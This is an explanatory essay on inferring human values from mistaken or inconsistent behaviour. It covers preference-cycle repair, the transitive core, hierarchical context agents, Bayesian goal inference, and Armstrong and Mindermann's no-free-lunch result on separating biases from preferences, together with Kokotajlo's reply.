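The squares of the original strengths add up to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and those of the fitted gaps to 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. The fit has therefore discarded about 93% of the squared strength of the comparisons as inconsistency. The discarded part is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5/3. The researcher can calculate this exactly and will know that something is badly wrong with the comparisons.

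But the calculation doesn't show where the error is. Going round the cycle, the strengths add up to 5, whereas for any utility function they would add up to 0. Changing any one comparison by 5 removes the inconsistency completely:

| Comparison taken to be the mistake | Utilities that fit the other two exactly | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A by 1 | A = 4, B = 2, C = 0 | A |
| A beats B by 2 | B = 3, C = 1, A = 0 | B |
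| B beats C by 2 | C = 3, A = 2, B = 0 | C |

All three repairs are the same size, and each makes a different option the best. Least squares avoids choosing among them by changing every comparison by 5/3, which would be reasonable if the person had made three equal errors. Armstrong's extra weighting changes the two stronger comparisons by 1.25 each and the weakest by 2.5. This assumes the weakest comparison is the most likely to be wrong, which is plausible for someone choosing between similar wallpapers but not for a smoker, whose craving may be stronger than any considered preference.

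In a post on locally non-transitive preferences, Jan Kirchner fitted utilities with a neural network. He simulated choices between pairs of items from a list and trained the network to give each item a utility, so that the utilities predicted the choices under the noisy-choice formula with α = 1. When the choices were consistent, the network put the items in the right order and spaced them about evenly. It also recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. When Kirchner built a cycle into the choices, the network still found a reasonable approximation to the utility function, but the utilities near the cycle were squashed together. A reader pointed out that the Hodge decomposition, a standard mathematical method, can fit utilities without a neural network. It splits any set of comparisons into a part that comes from a utility function and a cyclic part, as in the example above.

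Kirchner found the squashing encouraging because someone who can't reliably tell two outcomes apart may value them about equally. This is sensible if the cycle comes from near-indifference. But if three items form a cycle and there is nothing else to compare them with, the formula gives all three the same utility, even if the person cares a great deal about the differences and got one comparison badly wrong. Kirchner simulated the choices and put the cycle in deliberately, so his experiment can't show which explanation is more common in people.

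### Keeping only the safe comparisons

A more cautious researcher could refuse to rank options when the evidence conflicts. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, develops a rule of this kind for economists who want to infer a person's true preferences from choices that include mistakes. Write x ≽ y if the person's choices show x to be at least as good as y. The rule accepts x as truly at least as good as y if, for every option z,

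z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z

The transitive core keeps the comparison "x is at least as good as y" exactly when every option at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and whenever y is at least as good as some option, x is too. These comparisons never form a cycle, but they may leave some options unranked.

Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions. One of them forbids the researcher from inferring a preference that the choices don't show. Another requires the researcher to accept any comparison that isn't part of a cycle.

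The core keeps nothing from a strict cycle of three options, but it can keep quite a lot from longer cycles. Suppose a person compares ten numbered options in pairs and always picks the higher number, except that they pick option 1 over option 10. The core keeps all 28 comparisons among options 2 to 9 and drops the 17 that involve option 1 or option 10. Most people would guess that the one odd choice was a slip and that option 10 is really better than option 5, but the core leaves that comparison out.

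The core can sometimes recover preferences that the person's choices partly hide. For example, someone who likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of half a spoonful of sugar is indifferent between no sugar and half a spoonful, and between half a spoonful and a whole one, but prefers a whole spoonful to none. The core correctly ranks the whole spoonful first, the half second and no sugar last. Nishimura proves that this works for anyone who misses small differences in this way, as long as the options vary continuously and the best and worst are far enough apart.

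The same pattern can arise from a different mistake. Nishimura describes a person who discounts money steadily for short delays but treats all delays beyond a certain length as equal. Suppose that a year's delay halves the value of money to this person, and that two years feel no longer than one. They are indifferent between £100 now and £200 in a year, and between £200 in a year and £400 in two years. But when they compare £100 now with £400 in two years, they halve the £400 only once and prefer it. The core ranks £400 first, £200 second and £100 last, just as it ranked the coffees. If the person's real view is that each year halves the value, the three options are equally good and the preference for £400 over £100 is the mistake. The core then keeps the mistaken preference and discards the two correct indifferences.

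The indifferences were the errors in the coffee drinker's case, while the strict preference was the error for the person choosing between sums of money. The two sets of comparisons have exactly the same form, so no rule based only on the comparisons could treat them differently. A researcher can tell them apart by knowing something about taste or how people perceive time.

A mistake that never produces a cycle is harder still, because a combination rule won't detect it. A smoker who chooses to smoke every day is consistent, and Nishimura's conditions require the researcher to accept that choice as a true preference. Nishimura notes that economists don't adopt this principle where habit or temptation affects what people choose.

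When preferences conflict, Armstrong would explain the contradiction to the person and ask for a verdict. In *Toy model #6*, he recognises that the verdict may depend on how the question is put. He treats an answer as a strong candidate for what the person really wants if they tend to reach it after hearing most of the relevant arguments, but treats the preference as much weaker if small changes in the order of the evidence or the time for thought change the answer. The verdict could well settle the cycle between A, B and C, but it is another judgement from the same person, and the researcher has to assume that it is less likely to be a mistake than the comparisons it overrules.

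## Explaining mistakes at one level by the level below

A researcher could look for the cause of a mistake instead of relying on the person's own verdict. Someone who loses a race may not have cared about winning, or may have cared a great deal but steered badly. It is easier to tell which if the researcher already knows how well the person steers. The researcher hopes to repeat this at every level, using what they learn about small actions to explain failures in larger ones.

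### Context agents

Charlie Steiner's context agents, from *Hierarchical planning*, are a convenient model for this because they start with a rough plan and fill in the details as they go. Each context has states, actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and an inference function that works out the current state from everything the agent has done and observed. The reward function comes from outside the context, so the agent can use the same model of cycling to go to the store or visit a friend.

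The agent starts in a context c₀ with a reward function R₀. It infers its current state, searches for the policy that earns the highest reward, and selects that policy's first action, a. Some actions are basic, meaning that the agent can carry them out directly, as a person can tense a muscle. If a is basic, the agent performs it, records what it observes, and returns to c₀ and R₀ to plan again. Otherwise, a opens a new context with its own goal:

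T(c, a) = (c′, R′)

Here c is the current context, c′ is the new one, and R′ is the reward function the agent will use in c′. The agent then plans in c′ and repeats this process until it selects a basic action.

A racing driver's first context might contain states such as "third with two laps left" and actions such as "overtake at the next bend". Choosing to overtake opens a context about the bend, where the goal is to come out ahead of the car in front and the actions include braking late and turning in. Turning in opens a context about steering, where the chain ends because the actions are arm movements, which are basic.

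Because contexts can lead back to one another, an agent could loop forever without acting. Steiner therefore requires it to reach a basic action with probability 1, and suggests that some randomness in its choices would help it escape loops. A reader proposed a looser picture, in which many models run at once on different timescales and any of them can activate any other. Steiner agreed that this would be more human-like and more powerful, but he also wants his model to resemble how people think of their own thinking. If the reader's picture is right, there may not always be a definite "level below".

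A context agent looks for the best action in every context, but it can still fail. Its search may miss the best policy, or a context's prediction of what an action will achieve may be too optimistic. Suppose the driver expects overtaking to work, but steers so poorly that he often slides off the track. Given that expectation, overtaking was a sensible way to try to win. His poor steering is enough to explain his loss, so the loss needn't mean that he was irrational or didn't want to win. A researcher could explain the steering in the same way, perhaps by tracing it to slow reactions. At each step, a limitation at the level below explains what looked like irrationality.

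Steiner doesn't claim that all irrationality can be explained away like this. He introduced context agents mainly to study what values look like in an agent that plans in levels. Part of his answer is that lower contexts contain values as well as limitations, which complicates the hope of explaining mistakes by the level below. Someone who decides to "get some groceries" doesn't specify going to the store rather than robbing the neighbour, because the more detailed contexts settle that. Similarly, a driver might lose because he refuses to push a rival off the track. His failure also comes from a lower level, but it would be wrong to correct for it as if it were bad steering.

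### The driver who loses

The driver's case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the driver wants to win. A driver who wants to win loses 80% of the time if his steering is poor and 20% of the time if it is good. One who doesn't want to win loses 90% of the time, however well he steers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he wanted to win, given that he lost, is

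P(wants to win | lost) = 0.5 × P(lost | wants to win) / (0.5 × P(lost | wants to win) + 0.5 × 0.9)

This is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, with poor steering and 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, with good steering. The same loss is therefore strong evidence that a driver who steers well did not want to win, but almost no evidence of that for a driver who steers poorly.

A poor driver's loss is still evidence that he didn't want to win, though weaker than a good driver's, because even a poor driver loses slightly less often when he is trying. Each loss therefore slightly lowers the probability that he wants to win, and after ten losses in separate races it would be about 0.24. To become confident that he wants to win, the observer needs other evidence, such as hours of practice or an occasional victory. A single win at the first race would have raised the probability to 0.67 for the poor driver and 0.89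 for the good one.

An observer who gives even odds to good and poor steering ends up in between, at about 0.36. The loss also raises the probability of poor steering to 0.61. More races won't quickly separate the two explanations, since a driver who wants to win but can't steer loses nearly as often as one who doesn't care.

Steiner suggested a possible solution in reply to a reader who planned to model people as hierarchical planners and infer their goals and sub-goals. He imagined losing a racing game that he wanted to win, and asked how varied the data about him would have to be for a system to infer that he could tell good driving from bad, wanted to drive well, and lacked the low-level skills to do it. He thought racing-game data alone might be enough, even if nobody asked him about his goals, provided the data were diverse enough to show that his driving was bad for almost any goal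 he might have. The system could then take the bad driving as given and look for the simple goal that best explained the rest of his behavior.

Suppose the observer also watches the driver making deliveries, taking lessons and going to the supermarket, and sees him run wide on 8 of 20 bends. A poor driver runs wide on 40% of bends and a good one on 10%. Starting from even odds, the observer should now think the driver's steering is about 500 times more likely to be poor than good. The probability that he wanted to win the race he lost goes back up from 0.36 to 0.47.

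The evidence that the driver steers badly comes mostly from the variety of situations in which he runs wide. An observer who denied this fault would have to suppose that he also wanted to deliver parcels late, fail his lessons and scrape his car outside the supermarket. One fault explains all of this more simply than a collection of odd wishes. But the calculation uses known rates of running wide for good and poor drivers, whatever their goals, so it assumes that nobody simply enjoys wide corners.

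### Inferring values from other values

The driver's steering can explain why he didn't get what he wanted, but not why he wanted it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that many wants can be explained too, and that an observer can use these explanations to infer some of a person's values from their other values.

De Font-Reaulx points out that people never get to reveal most of their values. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Statistical methods can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but they need a lot of data and are least reliable in unprecedented situations, such as a new kind of catastrophe. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either.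 He can predict this because a scorpion threatens things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

His main example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. He proposes that the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is its intrinsic value, meaning how much the person values it for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes xᵢ that o affects, according to the person's own beliefs. In its simple version, the impact of o on an outcome x is

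Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

where ¬ means "not". The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, as far as x is concerned, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't.

Suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of catching it is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without. Her expected value is therefore −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without, so the vaccine's impact is 1.5. If the vaccine also gives her a sore arm worth −0.3, being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her overall. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero and being vaccinated would be worth −0.3 because of the sore arm.

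De Font-Reaulx notes that a full version of the formula should use what the person thinks o would cause, instead of what o is evidence of. For instance, people at high risk of flu might get vaccinated more often, but this shouldn't count as a sign that the vaccine causes flu.

An observer who knows that Miriam dislikes the flu and trusts the vaccine can predict that she will value being vaccinated. If they instead see her get the injection, they can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values avoiding the flu. The inference from the injection is weaker, since her employer might have required it. Other values can also reveal a mistake. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has more reason to think he mistook the can for tuna.

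De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss these connections. It might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and so provide no reason to think she minds the flu. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which a reward function only slightly confuses means with ends, but a system that optimises it performs very badly by the person's real standards. For example, if a winter without flu is worth 10 to Miriam and a system wrongly adds 0.1 for every injection, it will value 101 injections more than a healthy winter.

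The formula assumes that Miriam's wants follow from her beliefs about what leads to what, and the observer has to know those beliefs. The intrinsic values r(o) also have to come from outside the formula. The value of avoiding flu might depend partly on avoiding pain, but an outcome that affects nothing else the person cares about has only its intrinsic value. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. The formula can calculate the values of health and exercise from the value of avoiding pain, but it can't derive the value of avoiding pain itself.

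De Font-Reaulx concludes that the structure of human values makes them predictable, so they aren't irreducibly complex. This seems right for scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten things nearly everyone values. That structure helps less with two things someone values for their own sake, such as dancing and sweets, because neither value explains the other.

He also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, the formula can describe both what they want now and what they would want if they knew it was harmful, but it doesn't determine which of these an AI should serve.

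"Below" has nearly opposite meanings in Miriam's case and the driver's. The values below Miriam's wish for a vaccine are the ones she cares about most, while the driver hardly cares about the movements below his wish to win. A scheme could use both meanings, explaining wants by the ends they serve and failures by the means that didn't work. But it would have to keep them separate, because a more basic part of a plan isn't necessarily a more basic value.

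### Experiments on goals behind mistakes

Researchers have tested whether a program can recognise an agent's goal when the agent pursues it badly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled agents that search only so far ahead, act on a partial plan and then plan again. In one maze game, the agent wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead may use its key on the first of two doors and find that it can't open the second.

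Their program keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As it processes the agent's actions, it extends the plans and gives more weight to hypotheses that match those actions. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten attempts at the maze, six of them flawed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect. A program that assumed noisy choice reached only 0.51, partly because under that assumption an agent is fairly likely to undo what it has just done.

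The program also inferred real players' goals fairly well. Three-quarters of the way through a maze, it ranked the player's true goal first 79% of the time. In a block-stacking game, its accuracy dropped from 87% to 43% when artificial agents planned with a much cruder rule of thumb than the one in the program's model of them. Some of that drop came from the agents' more erratic behaviour, which any observer would find hard to interpret.

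Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, allowed for mistakes at three levels. An agent could confuse its goal, fail to plan far enough ahead, or carry out the wrong action. In a game of spelling words with blocks, one agent tried to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". Participants and the paper's model both inferred that the agent meant "pear". A model with noisy choice gave more weight to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

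The program's judgements correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 participants in the maze game and at 0.86 with those of 27 in the block game. To see whether every level mattered, the researchers removed one kind of mistake from the model at a time. Without short-sighted planning, the model did much worse when agents locked themselves out of reach of a gem, but slightly better when they took a few wrong steps. In the block game, noisy choice also explained planning mistakes well, probably because the agents corrected them within a move or two. Several levels of explanation therefore seem to help most when a mistake has lasting effects.

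These experiments support the idea that people infer someone's goals despite failures by separating goals from plans and actions. They are weaker evidence that a program could learn what someone values, because the participants chose from a short list of goals and the artificial agents had definite goals that the researchers knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats every goal as final, although people usually pursue goals for the sake of other goals.

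Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the fixed list of goals and lets the observer suggest goals from what it sees. If an agent puts an "i" on top of an "n", for example, "pink" becomes a candidate. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) is about sub-goals that a user hasn't mentioned, and treats choosing which ones to ask about as a planning problem. Such problems grow quickly with the number of sub-goals. A planner that tracks which of ten possible sub-goals an agent has achieved needs 1,024 copies of every state.

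Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, use an explicit hierarchy of tasks in which "make soup", for example, breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. They describe their method as the first of its kind to combine hierarchical planning with probabilities for the possible goals. Their model first selects how to break down each task, then the order of the actions, and finally how much of the plan an observer has seen.

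They tested it on simulated cooks who could be preparing any of more than a thousand combinations of dishes. They compared the full model with a simpler one, which assumes that cooks prefer plans that take less effort. They also compared it with an earlier program by Höller and colleagues, which gives a single answer without a probability. The table shows how often each put the right combination first when the observer saw every action up to a certain point.

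| Share of the cook's actions seen | Full model | Simpler model | Earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% |

The full model did best early on, when many meals were still possible. Later it fell behind, despite its richer hierarchy, because the simulated cooks always followed the optimal plan and the other methods modeled that behavior more accurately.

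Zhang and colleagues also show how an observer can fail when it doesn't allow for mistakes. In a simulation of someone making spaghetti carbonara, they inserted a stray action, adding milk to another pan. The earlier program inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the stray action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pan, the program found no explanation. In theory, their own framework can treat such actions as irrelevant and still give carbonara some probability, but they couldn't test this because they had no planning software that could run that version.

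*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models plans in fine detail, including the body that carries them out. The top level of the model consists of actions such as picking up a block. The next level consists of the paths that hands and feet follow, with some random error in where they end up. The bottom level simulates gravity and the forces between objects, so picking up one block can bring down others. The model gives higher probability to plans that use less kinetic energy.

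Shah and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants judged which of two block structures someone was trying to build, or which first action that person had taken. In the second, they judged whether a person had used one hand or two, and in the third, how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. The model's correlations with their judgements were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.91. Like the participants, the model rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavier stone ones, while a version without the physics did not distinguish between them.

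In the driver's case, an observer needs to judge difficulty, among other things, because failing at something hard is weaker evidence of a person's wishes than failing at something easy. The experiments didn't ask participants to distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of motivation, though. Shah and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to both, but they haven't yet done it.

Researchers have to give all these programs rules about error or random choice. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the observer infers goals and beliefs, but it still assumes that people choose actions by a version of the noisy formula. Alanqary and colleagues gave their agents a 5% chance of an unplanned action at each step in both games. In the block game, they added a 20% chance at each step that an agent would confuse its goal or, if already confused, recover it. They chose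 these rates and the model's other settings to match the participants' guesses as closely as possible.

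## The objection that the lowest level has nothing beneath it

A scheme that explains each mistake by the level below also needs rules about error, at least for the level where it starts. Charlie Steiner raised this in 2021 in reply to a reader's comment on the introduction to *Reducing Goodhart*. The reader didn't mind that people's preferences change with their environment, as long as each person has coherent preferences within every environment and about which environment to be in. Someone might want apples in their distant ancestors' world, Doritos today and, in some technological future, simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss. An AI would only have to check which environment the person was in to decide what to feed them.

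Steiner replied that people can be irrational within a single environment too. The reader's scheme seemed recursive to him because it built broad utility functions from local ones, down to a base level where someone infers utility functions directly from facts about the person. He argued that unless people act like rational maximisers at some level, the base level already has the problem, and no lower level can explain it away.

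### The argument step by step

Steiner made the point in a few sentences. Spelled out in full, which he didn't do, the argument might run like this:

1. To separate a person's mistakes from their preferences, a researcher needs a planner, an account of how the person's wants lead to behaviour.
2. A recursive scheme gets the planner for each level from what it has inferred at the level below.
3. The lowest level has no level below it.
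4. So the researcher has to assume the planner for the lowest level.
5. What the scheme infers at each higher level depends on what it inferred at the level below.
6. So every preference in the finished utility function depends on the assumed planner.

Let πₖ be the person's behaviour at level k, pₖ the planner for that level, and Rₖ the preferences the scheme infers there. The scheme infers Rₖ from πₖ and pₖ, and pₖ from Rₖ₋₁ and pₖ₋₁. At level 1, it needs p₁ to infer R₁, but it would have to infer p₁ from R₀ and p₀, which don't exist.

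In the racing driver example, an observer had to know how well the driver steers before judging from his losses whether he wanted to win. The observer learned this by watching where the car went on bends, assuming that the driver was trying to stay on the racing line. That assumption was part of the planner for the lowest level rather than something the observer inferred.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. A researcher who supposes that people make no mistakes in very small matters is still assuming a planner, one that does what is best. This planner would be correct if people really were rational at the lowest level, but the researcher would still have had to assume it.

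Premise 2 is easier to avoid, because it describes a design that a researcher could change. Few real proposals follow it strictly. Stuart Armstrong's agenda corrects partial preferences mostly with higher-order meta-preferences, and Steiner's context agents can move between contexts in a loop, so they may have no lowest level. The argument applies most directly to the hope of explaining every failure by looking at the level below it.

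The conclusion also implies only that the finished function depends on an assumption, which could be true. Someone who reads a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands evenly, and usually gets the temperature right. But they can also check the thermometer against another instrument. The assumed planner is more worrying if the researcher has nothing to check it against, and a theorem by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows that behaviour, at least, can't provide that check.

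### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

p(R) = π

They rightly call the proof trivial. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A person with this planner would behave the same way whether they wanted to win, lose or do something else entirely.

It's tempting to reply that a planner which ignores what the person wants isn't really a planner. But other planners fit as well. Consider a reward function that gives one point whenever the person does what they in fact do, and zero for anything else:

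R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

where s is the situation and a the action. A perfectly rational agent with this reward function would do exactly what the person does. So would an agent that always picked the worst action, if the reward function had its signs reversed. For the driver, this gives three readings of everything he does at the wheel:

| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses |
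|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | One point for whatever he in fact does, zero for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Anti-rational | Minus one point for whatever he in fact does, zero for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every action scores zero | Does the same thing whatever the scores are |

The same reversal works on more sensible accounts. Suppose the driver does in fact want to win but steers badly. His behaviour would fit equally well with the account that he wants to lose and is so perverse that he acts just like a clumsy driver who wants to win.

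Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards. Adding a constant to a reward function or doubling every score doesn't change the best behaviour, but this is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes either. Doubt can also arise because an observer has seen a person in too few situations, and more observation can remove it. But the theorem applies even when the observer knows the person's complete policy.

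An AI that serves the wrong reward function could also do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best score an agent could have achieved and the score it did achieve. If an AI has no information about which reward function is right, then whatever it does, its regret is at least half the worst possible for at least one reward function. For example, suppose the AI must help the driver either win or lose, and the outcome he wants is worth 1 and the other −1. If the AI guesses wrong, its regret is 2. If it flips a coin, it scores 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever outcome he wants, and no other strategy can guarantee less.

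### Poor steering or a taste for wide corners

The observer who watched the driver on deliveries, in lessons and on trips to the supermarket saw him run wide on 8 of 20 bends and concluded that he steers badly. A critic might say that he steers well and likes taking corners wide. If he has a 40% chance of running wide on any bend under both accounts, then any record of his driving is as probable under one account as under the other, and watching him take even 20,000 bends would not change the odds between them.

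The two accounts lead to very different conclusions about how much the driver wants to win. If he steers badly, his losses are almost no evidence either way, and he might want to win more than anything else. If he steers well and takes wide corners because he enjoys them, he could have stayed on the racing line, which on the figures used earlier would have raised his chance of winning from 20% to 80%. He gave up an average of 0.6 of a win to take wide corners for a whole race, so winning must be worth less to him than about 1.7 times as much as those corners. An AI that took him for a bad driver would offer him steering lessons, which he wouldn't want if he likes wide corners.

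An observer could test for an ordinary taste of this kind by raising the stakes. Suppose the driver has to get an injured friend to hospital and any wide corner could be fatal. A skilled driver who merely enjoys wide corners will take the bends properly, while a clumsy one will still run wide. Steiner's suggestion to collect varied data works partly because such data includes situations like this.

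But the theorem guarantees that the critic will always have an answer. If the driver runs wide on the way to the hospital, the critic can say that his taste for wide corners grows with the stakes, always enough to outweigh what he could lose. If the driver complains about his own steering, the critic can treat the complaint as more behaviour to explain and say that perhaps he enjoys complaining. One reader of a later debate about the theorem suggested that remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising" should help to rule out the sillier readings. Armstrong replied that a researcher first has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth.

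By this stage nobody would believe the critic, even though the critic's account predicts everything the driver does. People probably reject the account because it is contrived.

### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists routinely reject contrived theories by applying Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simplicity would lead an observer to the plausible reading of a person. They measure the complexity of a reading by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of its planner and reward function.

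Suppose someone has written the shortest program for the plausible reading, with its realistic planner and its realistic reward function. By adding a line that runs the planner on the reward function, they get the person's policy. A few more lines turn the policy into the rational, the anti-rational or the indifferent reading. If K stands for complexity, then

K(silly reading) ≤ K(plausible reading) + c

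where c is the length of the extra lines and doesn't depend on the person. If the plausible reading took a million bits and the extra lines took 200, none of the three silly readings would need more than 1,000,200 bits. The same construction works from any reading that fits the behaviour, including the simplest one, so the silly readings are always close to the simplest possible. The reversed reading, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, is about as simple as the plausible one because it differs only by two minus signs.

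The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the program for the plausible reading is just the digit 0. The result therefore holds only for reasonable languages, meaning those in which the extra lines are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't single out the plausible reading. The indifferent reading, for example, runs about as fast as the policy itself.

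So far this shows only that the silly readings are nearly as simple as the plausible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the plausible reading is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. One of their examples is an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate, for wine, and so on for every bias in every situation. The silly readings leave all of this out, since they imply that the person either never makes a mistake or always makes the same one.

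They add that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and that some people change their minds when they hear the other side. An account that separates someone's biases from their preferences therefore contains information about whoever separated them. Armstrong summarised this argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their complete policy, so a researcher who wants to infer them has to supply the rest as normative assumptions.

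### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that the plausible reading might still be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. The shortest program for the policy would then consist of a realistic planner and a realistic reward function. Since the silly readings are built from the policy, each would contain this whole program plus a few extra lines. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs would still hold, and Occam's razor would still select the plausible reading.

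A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve the prior probability of an explanation for every extra bit it needs, so a few bits can matter a lot. If a silly reading were only 10 bits longer than the plausible one, it would start out about 1,000 times less likely.

Kokotajlo argues that none of the reasons for the stronger conjecture count against this possibility. The plausible reading may be extremely complex, but that is a problem only if something shorter produces the same behaviour. It can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. For example, "a million nines" is much shorter than the number it describes, yet it also gives the number of digits.

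He also thinks the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. They could instead suppose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens, or that the initial conditions contain the whole of history and the laws do nothing. These silly theories are also easy to build from a sensible one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

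Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen in experiments nobody has done. For a person, the equivalent is working out their policy, and dividing that policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. A perfect reasoner with unlimited data could finish physics, but after learning everything about someone's policy it would still have to decide what they want. He also pointed out that nobody has found a simple way to extract a person's biases from their behaviour, which is some evidence that the plausible reading is longer. Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded. He thought physicists also need to know what would have happened if things had gone differently, which they can't learn from a list of actual events.

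The proof shows that the silly readings come close to the simplest, but Kokotajlo seems clearly right that it doesn't rule out the plausible reading being simpler still. His alternative, however, requires the shortest program for a person's behaviour to divide into a part for what they want and a part for how they pursue it, and he doubts that it does. He expects a better science of the mind to find many components. He also expects people to go on arguing about which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on, and simplicity wouldn't settle that argument.

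Armstrong draws a related distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. We can attribute preferences to people to predict what they will do, or to find out what would satisfy them. An attribution that is simple and predicts well may be useless for the second purpose. For example, assuming that a smoker always does what he wants is a good way to predict his behavior, but it may not help us find out what would satisfy him.

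Simplicity can still help a researcher choose between readings of a person's behaviour, if the researcher has already excluded the silly ones. Kokotajlo describes someone who professes to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and gives it to ineffective charities. This person may care and have three separate failings, or may just want people to think they care. Most of us would find the second, simpler explanation more convincing. Likewise, it was reasonable to prefer one fault in the driver's steering to a whole collection of odd wishes. But in both cases, the choice is between readings that people already recognise as ways a person could be, and a program would need some way to get that short list.

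### Whether small choices are safer

A defender of recursive schemes could accept all this and still hope that the base level is safe, because the choices there are so small that even a crude planner should be nearly right. When a researcher combines many of these choices, the errors may also cancel out, depending on what kind of errors they are.

Suppose a researcher makes n separate estimates of how much a person prefers one kind of thing to another. Each estimate is

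xᵢ = v + b + eᵢ

where v is the true strength of the preference, b is a bias that all the estimates share, and eᵢ is a random error that differs from one estimate to the next. Let the random errors have a typical size of 0.5 and let the shared bias be 0.1. When the researcher averages the estimates, the random error shrinks to 0.5/√n, but the average of n copies of 0.1 is still 0.1.

| Number of estimates | Random error of the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
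|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

(The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors.)

The first 100 estimates cut the typical error from 0.51 to 0.11. After that, more data hardly improve the answer, but they do make the researcher more confident in it. If the person is indifferent, so that v = 0, the average of 100 estimates will be about 0.1 with a random error of 0.05, and many researchers would take this for a weak but real preference. With 10,000 estimates, the average is 20 times its random error, and the preference would seem firmly established.

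A scheme that adds up local preferences, as Armstrong's does, also adds up the bias in them. Suppose someone makes ten small choices a day for a thousand days between a tempting option and a sensible one. The sensible option is better for them by 0.05 each time, or 500 over the 10,000 choices. If a bias of 0.1 favours the tempting option in every estimate, the estimated total will favour the tempting option by 500. The random errors add up to only about 50, so they are very unlikely to change which option comes out ahead.

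Averaging would work if the biases in small choices were independent and equally likely to point either way. Some errors are probably like this, such as misreading a menu. But temptation and habit tend to push people in the same direction repeatedly, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that many human biases are highly systematic. The researcher can also introduce a shared bias by using the same wrong planner for all of a scheme's base-level inferences, which repeats the error in each one.

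Small choices can also be hard to interpret. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to button 1, and a second press of X switches it back. We know the agent's whole algorithm, but we still can't say what it wants. Perhaps it wants to press button 0, and X is a kind of coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it has always wanted to press button 1, and X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys pressing. Dividing this behaviour into smaller pieces wouldn't help, because a single button press is already about as small as a choice can be.

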